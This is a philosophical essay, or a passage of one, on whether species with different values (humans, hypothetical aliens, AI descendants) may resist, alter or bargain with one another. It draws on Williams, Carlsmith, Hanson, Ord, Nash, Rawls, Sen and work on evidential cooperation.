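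Tigers also have no considered judgement about how to live that altering their descendants would override, so in this respect it should be easier to justify than altering Babyeaters. Yet many people who would want to stop the Babyeaters would leave tigers alone. They could say that a Babyeater child understands more of what is happening to it than a deer does and loses a richer life, or that tigers need meat whereas Babyeaters no longer need to eat their young. They could also say that we don't understand ecosystems well enough to interfere. That is a good reason for humans today, but it would not apply to a species that could predict the consequences and repair any damage.

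## Whether a species may defend its values because they are its own

Bernard Williams imagined humans facing a species of this kind in "The Human Prejudice", a lecture published posthumously in 2006. His aliens are benevolent, fair-minded and better informed than we are. After studying human history, they conclude that the universe would be better off without our prejudices. In one version, they offer to remove them painlessly, along with as many of our cultural peculiarities as necessary. In another, they decide that humans will never improve and must be got rid of. If some humans agreed with the aliens and helped them, Williams thought the only question left to ask would be "Which side are you on?"

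Grau (2016), in *A Sensible Speciesism?*, defends the lecture and quotes much of it. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Nothing matters from the point of view of the universe. Things matter only to beings who care about them.
2. Humans value reason, language and culture, but the universe isn't "cheering on" whoever has them. Valuing these things therefore has no firmer foundation than valuing humans because they are human.
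3. Loyalty to one's species is an ethical idea that people already have. They act on it whenever they give someone special consideration for being human.
4. So humans can resist the aliens out of loyalty, without first showing that the universe would be worse without them.

Williams compared the resisters to a people defending its culture against a group that wants to absorb it. He knew that lies and violence often accompany such loyalty, and he thought human sympathy should extend to other animals. But he doubted that people who rejected all loyalty to humanity could consistently resist the aliens. Such people would have to suspect that any reluctance to help the aliens was one more self-serving prejudice.

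### Singer, Savulescu and Diamond

Peter Singer replied in 2009 that loyalty can't decide the matter, because nationalists and racists can also stand by their tribe, right or wrong. His answer to Williams's question was "I'm on the side that does what is right." If a fair and well-informed judge found that removing humans was the only way to avoid much greater injustice and misery, Singer would accept the verdict.

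Williams tried to distinguish loyalty to humanity from racism. Racists who defend their views seldom cite race alone. They claim, for example, that other races are less intelligent, and such claims are rationalisations. People who favour humans openly give someone's being human as their reason and feel no need to add another. The bioethicist Julian Savulescu objected in 2010 that this difference is accidental, since a racist could drop the claims about intelligence and simply prefer his own race. Grau answers that Williams was describing how these attitudes usually work, not how they must work. This is a fair reading of Williams, but it leaves Singer's problem unsolved. A racist who made no false claims would still be wrong, and Williams needs some other way to explain why.

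His reason for treating loyalty to one's species differently from loyalty to one's race works against him when the other species is intelligent. Oppressed humans can demand a justification for their treatment, whereas other animals never will. Pebble sorters could demand one too. If that is why loyalty to one's race is a poor excuse for mistreating other people, then loyalty to one's species is also a poor excuse for mistreating pebble sorters.

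Savulescu also rejected the claim that valuing reason or feeling is no better justified than valuing humans. He thought pain is bad and gives us a reason to relieve it, whether or not we care. But being human is only a matter of genes or the ability to interbreed, which he considered morally arbitrary. He thought we would hardly mind if we discovered that half of all humans were made of silicon.

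Under this view, humans could have demanding obligations when they meet superior beings. Savulescu wrote that we might have reason to save or create such beings "rather than continue the human line". He added that people could still resist out of self-interest. Grau objects that this changes the subject, because Williams had asked whether someone without loyalty to humanity could have a *moral* justification for resisting.

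The philosopher Cora Diamond defended Williams and thought that Singer and others had misread him. Her own work suggests an answer to the charge that species membership is arbitrary. In a 1978 essay, she pointed out that we don't eat our dead, even when someone has died in an accident and the meat would be good. The dead person's interests can't explain this. Diamond thought that practices such as naming babies and holding funerals help form our idea of a human being, which is much richer than the biologist's. Grau uses a similar idea to answer the silicon example, arguing that we would go on treating our silicon neighbours as human because they would still belong to the kind we have always lived among.

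This is a good answer to Savulescu, but it changes what the loyalty is to. If "human" refers to a shared form of life, aliens could destroy what Williams wanted to defend without changing any human genes, and beings with no human ancestors might come to share that life. Babyeaters could also say that nobody who spares their young is really a Babyeater, but a practice isn't good just because it helps form a species' idea of itself.

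### Aliens who count everyone equally

Baum, Haqq-Misra and Domagal-Goldman (2011), in *Would Contact with Extraterrestrials Benefit or Harm Humanity?*, explain why a species that cares about everyone, like Williams's aliens, might not leave humans alone. They distinguish selfish extraterrestrials, which value only their own lives, welfare or other properties as ends in themselves, from universalist ones, which value these things equally wherever they occur. Selfish ones might enslave us, keep us as pets or try to convert us to their beliefs. Universalists would have no bias against us, but they could still harm us if they could produce more of what they valued without us.

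Suppose Earth could support either 8 billion humans with a wellbeing of 5 each or 20 billion aliens with a wellbeing of 8 each. Total wellbeing would be 40 billion with the humans and 160 billion with the aliens. Universalists who wanted to maximise the total would replace us, even though they would give each human as much weight as each alien.

Universalists who valued civilisations might also attack us to protect other civilisations. Baum and colleagues suggest that such universalists could see from changes in Earth's atmosphere how fast we are expanding, and conclude that we would eventually threaten our neighbours. They would prefer us to change our ways, and would destroy us only if they doubted that we could. If they knew how to rewrite human values, they might therefore consider doing so more merciful than destroying us.

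Williams also objected to impartiality because he thought that an observer who felt all the world's suffering would find it unbearable and want to annihilate the planet. Singer and Savulescu replied that this follows only if the observer ignores happiness. Grau thinks that even the world's pleasures would be little consolation for so much pain. But aliens could count everyone's pain without feeling it, as a health ministry counts the sick. The example of the 20 billion aliens is a better objection to maximising, because those aliens take happiness fully into account.

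### Three grounds for resisting

Humans who refuse to let aliens change them could say that their values are correct, that these values are their own, or that every species is entitled to govern its own development. One way to test each answer is to imagine a weaker species giving it to humans.

If human values are correct, changing them would make things worse, and benevolent aliens should care about that. But this defence fails if we are mistaken. Williams's aliens may be right about us, and we can't rule this out just by consulting the values they question. The defence looks even worse when humans are the stronger species. Suppose we are right that welfare matters more than prime numbers. If only correct values deserved protection, we would be free to rewrite the values of every pebble sorter, even though their sorting hurts nobody.

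Any species, including the Babyeaters, can truthfully say that its values are its own. Humans who defend their values on this ground must accept that Babyeaters have a reason to fight back, but they needn't accept that humans have a reason to stop. Two football teams can both have a reason to win. Loyalty to their own values explains why humans would resist the aliens, but it gives the aliens no reason to leave humans alone.

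The philosopher G. A. Cohen argued that we have reason to keep a valuable thing even if we could replace it with something somewhat better. This might give a species a reason to defend its values because they are its own. Outsiders can also recognise this kind of value, so we might hesitate to replace the pebble sorters' civilisation with a slightly happier one. However, Cohen's argument applies only to things that are already worth something, so it would not help the Babyeaters defend their hunts.

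It is also unclear who "we" are, a problem the philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises in a 2024 series of essays about AI and control. Some people fear that if beings with even slightly different values controlled the future, it would contain almost nothing of worth. But humans have different values too. Some of Carlsmith's friends would be happy with people having perfect experiences inside machines, a future that Yudkowsky thinks would lose nearly everything that matters. By this reasoning, each of us could trust only ourselves, and perhaps only our present selves, since reading a book or falling in love might change what we value. Williams could reply that loyalty doesn't depend on having identical values, as it doesn't within families, but he would then be defending humans more than any particular set of human values.

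The claim to self-government works better when the roles are reversed. If humans make this claim against the aliens, they must also grant it to the pebble sorters, even if that means letting them cover a planet with heaps. The stronger side then has a reason to hold back, whether or not it knows better. *Star Trek*'s "prime directive" is a strict rule of this kind, forbidding interference with less developed civilisations. Speaking of Research's *Gorgons Visit Earth* (2011), a blog post about whether aliens might experiment on us, argues that if humans could think of such a rule, more rational and moral aliens surely would too. That is too optimistic, because universalists who wanted to maximise wellbeing would respect self-government only where it increased wellbeing.

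Such a strict rule would also be a bad one. Aliens who followed it while watching Earth in 1750 would have let the slave trade continue. Enslaved people weren't governing their own development, and it didn't help them that other humans were. A species' claim to govern itself must therefore depend on the claims of its members, and it is weakest where some members rule others by force.

### Descendants with other values

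If we may protect our values from aliens because those values are ours, the same reason might permit us to stop our great-grandchildren from abandoning them. Respect for self-government could lead to the opposite conclusion, that our great-grandchildren may choose their own values.

Robin Hanson thinks we should let our descendants' values change. In *AI Fear Is Mostly Fear of Future*, on Overcoming Bias, he expects them to change a great deal, because human culture is very flexible and has changed about as fast as technology and the economy, and he expects that pace to increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI, and some of us may live to see them become more powerful than we are. In *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025), Hanson argues that if we had to fear AIs because training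 had given them unpredictable desires, we would also have to fear any descendants changed by selection or culture.

Robin Hanson regards AIs as our descendants too. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he compares them to people who settle in space. He thinks we would be wrong to forbid anyone to leave Earth because space dwellers might one day dominate it, since they would be our descendants. He expects AIs to inherit much of our culture, including laughter, friendship and law. He also argues that natural selection favours instincts to support one's descendants, however strange they are. That is a weak reason to welcome AIs, since what selection favours isn't always good. The Babyeaters in Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Three Worlds Collide* make a similar appeal to evolution to defend eating their children.

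Hanson's better argument is that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't make sure we would share their values. Carlsmith replies that even descendants who wanted to maximise suffering would be glad we hadn't stopped them, so such approval proves little. He thinks we should ask instead whether the Greeks would have been glad on reflection. If someone could have convinced Aristotle that slavery was wrong, making slavery permanent would have been a mistake by his own standards.

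But Hanson thinks competition and accident changed human values more than reasoning did. If so, we might have horrified the Greeks even after they had reflected carefully, and it is hard to see why their example should persuade us to accept descendants who would horrify us. Carlsmith's objection seems right, though he shares some of Hanson's discomfort with controlling the future. He distinguishes such control from brainwashing. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips, and someone diverts it to a button that will create Bill, who cares about moral duties. Nobody has brainwashed Sally, because she never existed. But as with the pebble sorters' eggs, the absence of brainwashing doesn't show that choosing the next generation's values is acceptable.

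Hanson has written on Overcoming Bias that we should try to stop later civilisations from throwing away cherished parts of our culture. We can do this and still let values change, as long as we offer our descendants what we love without forcing them to love it.

Hanson thinks that older and newer minds living side by side need shared laws more than shared values. His *Prefer Law to Values*, on Overcoming Bias, compares humans among much more capable robots to people choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to offer, so they mainly need neighbours who respect their property. One critic, in *How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?*, replies that it would be far better if the robots wanted us to be happy than if they merely traded with us. That is true, but only someone who designs their neighbours can make that choice. Carlsmith raises the more serious worry that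 laws may stop protecting humans once others hold most of the power. Humans would then depend on the stronger side's restraint, as Hume's weaker creatures do.

### Niceness and boundaries

In another essay in the series, Carlsmith describes what that restraint might consist of. He argues that a nice agent gives other agents' preferences some weight for their own sake. If aliens don't want to die, this is itself a reason not to kill them, even if their values seem pointless to us. He thinks humans should try to be beings that aliens wouldn't be afraid to create.

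Nice agents also respect boundaries. People control their own bodies, homes and property, and others may not take these over just because they could use them better. Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding humans who spend their spare money on paperclips, which they stack in their garages and gardens. A liberal society would leave them alone, as it does stamp collectors and Mormons. He thinks a powerful human visitor should show similar tolerance to a peaceful alien civilisation that spent everything on paperclips, and should mostly leave it alone, even if it had very little happiness, provided it had no suffering.

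Tolerance is harder when resources nobody owns are at stake. Suppose the paperclip lovers work harder than everyone else, never cheat, and gradually become able to claim nearly all the galaxies within reach. Everyone else keeps a large and secure territory, but most of the future consists of paperclips. Carlsmith would consider this a catastrophic waste. Still, he thinks it would be more like losing a race to settle empty land than like being invaded, so it wouldn't justify the kind of force an invasion would. Those who care about love and joy could compete fairly for the galaxies. He thinks some of them must have enough power to keep love and joy in existence, because respecting boundaries doesn't guarantee a good future.

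A universalist could ask why anyone should respect a boundary when crossing it would do more good. Carlsmith answers that the more differences in values we let justify force, the more we are asking for either constant violence or a world where everyone has the same values. This argument is persuasive when neither side is sure of winning or of being right, but less so to aliens who could change us quickly and painlessly. He doesn't claim that all agents would come to accept his view, so humans could follow it when they are the stronger party and still meet a stronger species that doesn't.

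### Victims inside the boundary

Tolerance can also leave people at the mercy of those who rule them. In the 1990s, Susan Moller Okin argued in "Is Multiculturalism Bad for Women?" that giving special rights to minority cultures in liberal states often strengthens the men who control women and girls within them. She wanted governments to hear from younger women in these groups, and not only from the leaders, before granting such rights. Humans who negotiated only with hive colonies or adult Babyeaters would make the mistake she described.

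Carlsmith agrees that boundaries have limits. Nobody may torture a child at home, and a country's borders don't entitle its government to commit genocide. Outsiders may cross a boundary to stop someone inside from violating another person's boundaries. He notes that Yudkowsky's humans decide to use force against a species that eats its children, not one that merely makes paperclips.

This solves the problem when both sides agree on what counts as a violation. But the hive species doesn't recognise any boundary around a single worker, while the Super Happy People see an urgent need to intervene wherever a child is in pain. Carlsmith admits that his kind of tolerance isn't neutral and has to draw on particular human values. Outsiders can rely less on their own values if they ask those they mean to help what they want. Some of the hundred workers a colony is about to work to death would say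 they prefer to live.

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas argued in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003) that a liberal society should tolerate even illiberal communities, provided that their members are free to leave. Humans could apply this to the hive species by offering refuge to any worker who wanted it and stopping her colony from dragging her back. Workers who preferred to die for the colony could stay, and nobody would have to change anyone's values. But the right to leave is of little use to a worker who has never heard of anywhere else to go, and even less to a young Babyeater in a pen, so outsiders who want to protect them have to do more than offer refuge.

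Williams's aliens could make the same case for farmed chickens, which can't leave or ask for help. If humans may use force to save Babyeater children, they can't reply that eating chicken is part of human life. Humans could argue that a chicken has less to lose than a child, but the aliens might still think that the number of birds and their poor conditions justified closing the farms. If the aliens then wanted to remove humans' taste for meat as well, humans would have a much stronger objection, because the chickens would already be safe.

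## Compromise between species with different values

Humans and aliens could argue about chickens for centuries without either side changing its mind, but they would still have to settle what each may do. They could divide territory, so that each side lives by its own values. They could trade favours, each doing something that matters more to the other than to itself. Or they could merge their values, altering both sides until they want the same things, which is the only one of these options that produces convergence in the strict sense.

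Trade can leave both species better off than splitting each resource equally. Suppose humans and pebble sorters have to share 100 ocean planets and 100 dry ones. Humans value an ocean planet at 3 units and a dry one at 1, while pebble sorters, who want gravel, value them the other way round. If each species takes half the planets of each kind, each gets 50 × 3 + 50 × 1 = 200 units. If humans take all the ocean planets and pebble sorters take all the dry ones, each gets 300. Both gain because their values differ, and two species that preferred ocean planets to the same degree could not both gain from this trade.

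### Moral trade

*Moral Trade* (Ord, 2015) describes exchanges that are possible only because people have different moral views. In one example, Victoria is a vegetarian who wants to reduce animal suffering. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and thinks animals don't matter morally. He agrees to stop eating meat if she gives 1 per cent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice for something the other considers important, and both think the world is better for it.

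People can trade even when they want opposite things. Suppose Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to one for gun control. Their donations would roughly cancel out, so they agree to give the $2,000 to Oxfam, which both support. Two species arming against each other could likewise spend their weapons budgets on a shared cause, if they had one.

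Sometimes no single option is better for both sides than acting separately. Two people might achieve more by working together, even though each would slightly prefer carrying on alone to joining the other's project. Ord suggests that they toss a coin to choose between the projects. Alternatively, the person whose project they choose could move some donations to the other's favourite charity.

The main obstacle is trust. Victoria has to trust that Paul isn't secretly eating meat and that he wouldn't have become a vegetarian anyway. Inspections or deposits can help with the first problem. The second is harder, because Paul himself may not know what he would have done. Humans would find it harder still to judge what an alien species would have done without a deal. Ord adds that following a strict rule against breaking promises makes someone a better partner, since under most forms of consequentialism,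 which judges acts by their results, people should break an agreement whenever that does more good.

Offers can also encourage the behaviour they are meant to stop. If humans paid the Babyeaters for every child they spared, the Babyeaters could spawn more children and collect more money. Ord thinks people would stop making such offers if they came to believe the offers made things worse overall. But someone who sees a particular child in the pen may find it very hard to stop paying.

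Moral trade does not change values, at least at first. Ord cites Aristotle's view that people become just by doing just acts, and suggests that someone who gives up meat as part of a bargain may grow more compassionate. If so, trade could slowly make values converge somewhat. This is plausible for Paul, who already cares about people, but a pebble sorter who spared a city under a treaty for a thousand years might still not care about the people in it.

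### Merging values

Two species could also look for something that satisfies both sets of values, which Forethought calls a hybrid good. People who care only about bliss and people who care mainly about wisdom might create a society whose members are very blissful and very wise. Similarly, a species that wants as much music as possible and one that wants as many descendants as possible might agree to produce many descendants who make music.

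The two species could compromise by treaty and keep their old values. If they instead altered themselves to want musical descendants for their own sake, much as the Super Happy People proposed altering all three species' values, neither would have any reason to cheat afterwards. Merging their values therefore solves the problem of trust better than a treaty would. But they would have to decide how much weight each set of values gets, and they might never be able to undo the merger. If one species is much stronger, it will probably insist on the larger weight.

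### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash worked out how two rational parties might divide the gains from an agreement. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, assumes that they bargain equally well and know each other's preferences. He also requires that:

1. they don't settle for one outcome if another would be better for both;
2. if their situations are exactly alike, they gain equally;
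3. ruling out bargains they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference to the one they choose.

Nash proved that only one solution meets these conditions, provided that the units used to measure each party's preferences don't affect the outcome. The parties choose the outcome that maximizes the product of their gains, measured against what each would have without an agreement.

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter. Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, which Bill values at 8 in total. In return he gets a pen, a toy and a knife, which he values at 20, so he gains 12. Jack gives up things he values at 4 for things he values at 9, so he gains 5. The product of their gains is 60, and no other swap gives a higher product. We can't conclude that Bill did better than Jack, because each man's numbers measure only his own preferences.

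Suppose two species have to divide 100 units of territory, and each values every unit equally. If conflict would leave the first with *a* units and the second with *b*, the first species' share *x* should maximise (*x* − *a*)(100 − *x* − *b*), which gives *x* = (100 + *a* − *b*)/2.

| What conflict would leave them | What they agree on | Gain for each over conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 20 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 30 |
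| 0 and 60 | 20 and 80 | 20 |
| −30 and 10 | 30 and 70 | 60 |

In the second case, the weaker species has good reason to accept, because it gets 20 units instead of nothing and gains as much over conflict as the stronger species does. But its share is only a fifth of the territory solely because it would lose a war, so a bargain can be rational for both sides and still reproduce the balance of power between them.

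The third case is worse. Two equal species could have split the territory evenly, but the second has built a weapon that would add 10 units to its own losses in a war and 50 to the first's. A war would then leave the first worse off than if it had nothing. The second's share rises from 50 to 70, and it never has to use the weapon.

Nash's first paper excluded such cases by assuming that neither party could affect the other's wellbeing without its consent, so parties that failed to agree would leave each other alone. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (1953), Nash extended the theory to situations in which threats can play a role.

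### Fairness and threats

In 1955 the philosopher R. B. Braithwaite used game theory to work out a fair division of playing time between two musicians. Matthew plays the trumpet and Luke plays the piano, and each spoils the other's music if they play at the same time. Matthew would rather they both played than neither, while Luke would rather neither played than both. Matthew can therefore threaten to play regardless, and Braithwaite's solution gives him 26 evenings to Luke's 17.

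Rawls (1958), in *Justice as Fairness*, objects that if Matthew were a jazz drummer who didn't care whether Luke played, the same method would let Matthew play whenever he liked. Rawls concludes that "To each according to his threat is hardly the principle of fairness." He thinks people should first agree on general principles for judging complaints, knowing that these would also bind them in circumstances they couldn't foresee. Each would then want rules that were tolerable even if an enemy assigned them their place. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of Rawls's view, that a fair agreement must eliminate the bargaining advantages people have accumulated through history.

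Rawls seems right about fairness, but in 1958 he also assumed that the parties were equal enough in power that none could normally dominate the others. Species that meet in space may be as unequal as humans and the weaker creatures Hume imagined. Rawls can describe a fair bargain to the stronger species, but it would want one only if it already cared about fairness.

### When acceptance under threat is consent

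A weak species that takes 20 units to avoid a war could, in a sense, have said no. In 1969 the philosopher Robert Nozick proposed telling threats from offers by comparing a proposal with what would otherwise have happened. In one of his examples, a slave owner who beats his slave every morning says he will not do so tomorrow if the slave does something for him. That is better than what the slave is used to, but Nozick thought it was a threat because the owner had no right to beat him at all.

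The figures 0 and 60 could describe either a threat or an offer. If the stronger species would otherwise seize the weaker one's planets, it is offering to leave part of what it has no right to take, and the weaker species' acceptance doesn't give it a right to the rest. If the planets belong to nobody and only the stronger species has ships that can reach them, the weaker species would lose nothing by refusing, and the 20 units are an offer. Nash's formula gives the same answer in both cases, so we can't tell from the bargain alone whether anyone has consented.

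A forced agreement may still be worth keeping. In *Leviathan* (1651), Thomas Hobbes held that a weak prince who makes a bad peace out of fear is bound by it. If nobody kept such promises, a winning army would have less reason to stop fighting. Under modern international law, however, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in breach of the United Nations Charter (Vienna Convention, 1969). The loser can have reason to keep the peace even if the winner has no right to what it took, so the two positions are less opposed than they seem. Akon might therefore have had good reason to keep his word to the Super Happy People, but his acceptance would not have made the new human values freely chosen.

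### Values about how others live

Division works only if neither side minds much what the other does at home. A border would not make human pain easier for the Super Happy People to bear.

In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen proved that even a minimal respect for private choice can conflict with the principle that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, society should prefer it too. His example concerns a single copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. A prude would most like nobody to read it, but he would rather read it himself than have a more impressionable man read it. The other man would most like the prude to read it, would next prefer to read it himself, and would least like nobody to read it.

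Each man should presumably decide about his own reading. If the choice is between the prude reading the book and nobody reading it, the prude decides not to read it. If the choice is between the other man reading it and nobody reading it, the other man decides to read it. So respect for private choice favours the other man reading the book, but both men would prefer the prude to read it instead. Whichever outcome society chooses, either respect for private choice or respect for the men's shared preference favours a different one.

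Suppose the Super Happy People can't bear human grief. Their first choice is that nobody grieves, and their second is that they grieve instead of humans, because they think they would cope better. Humans would most like the Super Happy People to grieve, because they think the Super Happy People would learn something from it. Their second choice is to go on grieving themselves, and their last is that nobody grieves. If each species decides for itself, humans grieve and the Super Happy People don't, although both species would prefer the Super Happy People to grieve instead.

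The obvious solution is a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the other man agrees not to. Sen objected that someone would have to check that both kept their word, and that liberals should dislike such checking. Enforcing a similar contract between species might require inspectors to look inside every human mind for signs of grief.

A species can even get a larger share by hating how its neighbour lives. Suppose again that conflict would be worth 20 to each side. One species values only the units it holds. The other also loses a unit of value for every unit its neighbour holds. An equal split would be worth 50 − 50 = 0 to this intolerant species, so it would rather fight. The Nash solution gives it 70 units and its tolerant neighbour 30. A species that understood this might teach its children to hate how its neighbours live.

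Mill would have given such disgust little weight. That seems the right way to avoid rewarding intolerance, but bargainers also need to distinguish disgust from concern for victims. Humans who want to stop the Babyeaters are distressed too, but their reason for acting is the harm to the children. The children take no part in the negotiations, and as Ord acknowledges, moral trade is only sure to improve things in the view of those who trade.

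### Whether trade could replace convergence

In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill ask whether most people with power would come to recognise what makes the future good and be moved to bring it about. They think this is unlikely even in fairly good conditions, partly because they believe that very few possible futures come close to the best one. Even two people who both became classical utilitarians, and so agreed that only pleasure and pain matter, would still have to agree on which experiences are best and what kinds of brain produce them most efficiently. Moorhouse and MacAskill say that if there are no moral facts to guide them, their chances of agreeing are like those of two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

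Moorhouse and MacAskill find it less plausible than it first appears that humans will converge on values with one another but not with aliens, as many people expect. They argue that what humans have in common is too vague to settle the details of their values. If humans did converge, the cause would have to be something about the world itself, such as much stronger arguments for one view, and this would presumably affect aliens too.

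Wealth might help if people ran out of things to want for themselves and spent the rest on others. But selfish people can always want more, even whole galaxies, and billionaires currently give away only about 6 per cent of what their fortunes would earn at a 5 per cent return.

Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about trade. They consider a future in which only a minority, perhaps as small as one person in a million, comes to hold the correct moral view and wants to act on it. Suppose most people want a pleasant, fairly ordinary utopia, while a few want as much total happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way, and the minority could take every other galaxy within reach. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

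This works because the majority is easy to satisfy. If each side wants as much as possible of a different, very specific thing, a compromise will hardly be better for either than keeping its own resources. Similar values don't necessarily help. If Annie and Bob both care most about worship but serve different gods, each may have more to gain from a deal with Claudia, who cares about the environment, than from one with the other. Similarly, humans might find it easier to trade with pebble sorters than with a species that also wanted to fill every planet with families, but of its own kind.

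Trade could also fail because a few people hold all the power, or because a majority bans something that only a minority values. But Moorhouse and MacAskill worry most about threats. Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, so she can threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. Whether he gives in or refuses, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, and so lose most of what they have to those who do.

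If people use 1 per cent of all resources to carry out threats, and bad things count only as much as good ones, the future loses about 2 per cent of its value. If bad things count 100 times as much, the future's value is 99 − 100 = −1, which is worse than nothing. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that a legal system could reliably prevent such threats, since existing laws on blackmail and duress don't rule them all out.

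A species might protect itself from threats by changing its own values slightly. In 2018 the researcher Tobias Baumann suggested that an agent could adopt a surrogate goal, which means coming to hate something harmless as much as the thing it really wants to prevent. If Bob came to dread the making of some useless object as much as the mistreatment of animals, Alice might threaten to make the object instead. Bob might still give in and lose resources, but if Alice carried out her threat, no animal would suffer. This would work only if Alice believed that Bob's new dread was real and she had no reason to prefer the old threat.

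These considerations raised MacAskill's estimate of the future's expected value, if humanity survives, from less than 1 per cent of what it could be to between 5 and 10 per cent. His estimate is for a future that begins with humans. Species with separate origins might have more to trade, because their values would probably differ more, but they would start without a shared court or long experience of each other's honesty.

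### Cooperation without contact

Most civilisations may be too far apart to ever exchange goods or messages. In 2017 Caspar Oesterheld proposed that they could cooperate anyway, an idea he called multiverse-wide superrationality and others now call evidential cooperation in large worlds.

It relies on the idea that your own decision is evidence of what similar minds will decide. Suppose you play a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the same payoffs as before, and the other player will make the same choice as you with probability *p*, although neither of you can influence the other. If you cooperate, you can expect 3*p* points. If you cheat, you can expect *p* + 5(1 − *p*), or 5 − 4*p*. You can therefore expect more points if you cooperate when *p* is more than 5/7, or about 0.71, even though you will never meet again.

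A much weaker connection might be enough if there are many distant civilisations. Suppose we could give up 1 unit of what we value to promote what other species value. If doing so were evidence that each of 1,000 distant civilisations was 1 percentage point more likely to do something worth 3 units to us, we could expect 30 units in return. We would never see those benefits, so they matter only to a species that cares what happens in places it can never reach.

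The argument assumes that the decisions of distant civilisations are correlated with ours even when their values aren't, and that this correlation gives us a reason to act. Causal decision theorists, who think we should consider only what our choices bring about, reject the second assumption. They argue that our sacrifice can't change what the distant civilisations do, so we would be 1 unit better off if we kept what we had.

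Even those who accept the second assumption have reason to doubt that the correlation is strong. In *Implications of ECL*, Lukas Finnveden considers two factions with opposed values. If a member of one faction stops fighting and works for something both factions want, this may be evidence that members of the other faction on some distant planet will do the same. But it may mainly be evidence about people who share the first person's values. Finnveden guesses that his own decisions are at least 10 per cent as informative about people who don't share his values as about those who do. He would be surprised if the argument required us to give random alien values more than half the weight of our own.

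He calls all this speculative. We also don't know what distant species want, and he thinks our descendants will be better placed to find out. He suggests that the argument may change our treatment of aliens mainly by making us care more about how AI from Earth would affect them. But learning more first can reduce the influence of someone who reasons this way, because they can influence only what they don't yet know. People who understood this might rush into unwise commitments.

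Andrew Critch suggested in 2023 that civilisations reasoning about one another from afar would arrive at simple norms that most could accept, such as respecting boundaries, more readily than at elaborate bargains. Simple norms are easier to guess without communicating. But the hive species would draw its boundaries around colonies rather than workers. Weak species would also have little to offer in return. A powerful species would spare a weak one on these grounds only if some distant civilisations already cared about the weak enough to prefer sparing them to other uses of the same resources.
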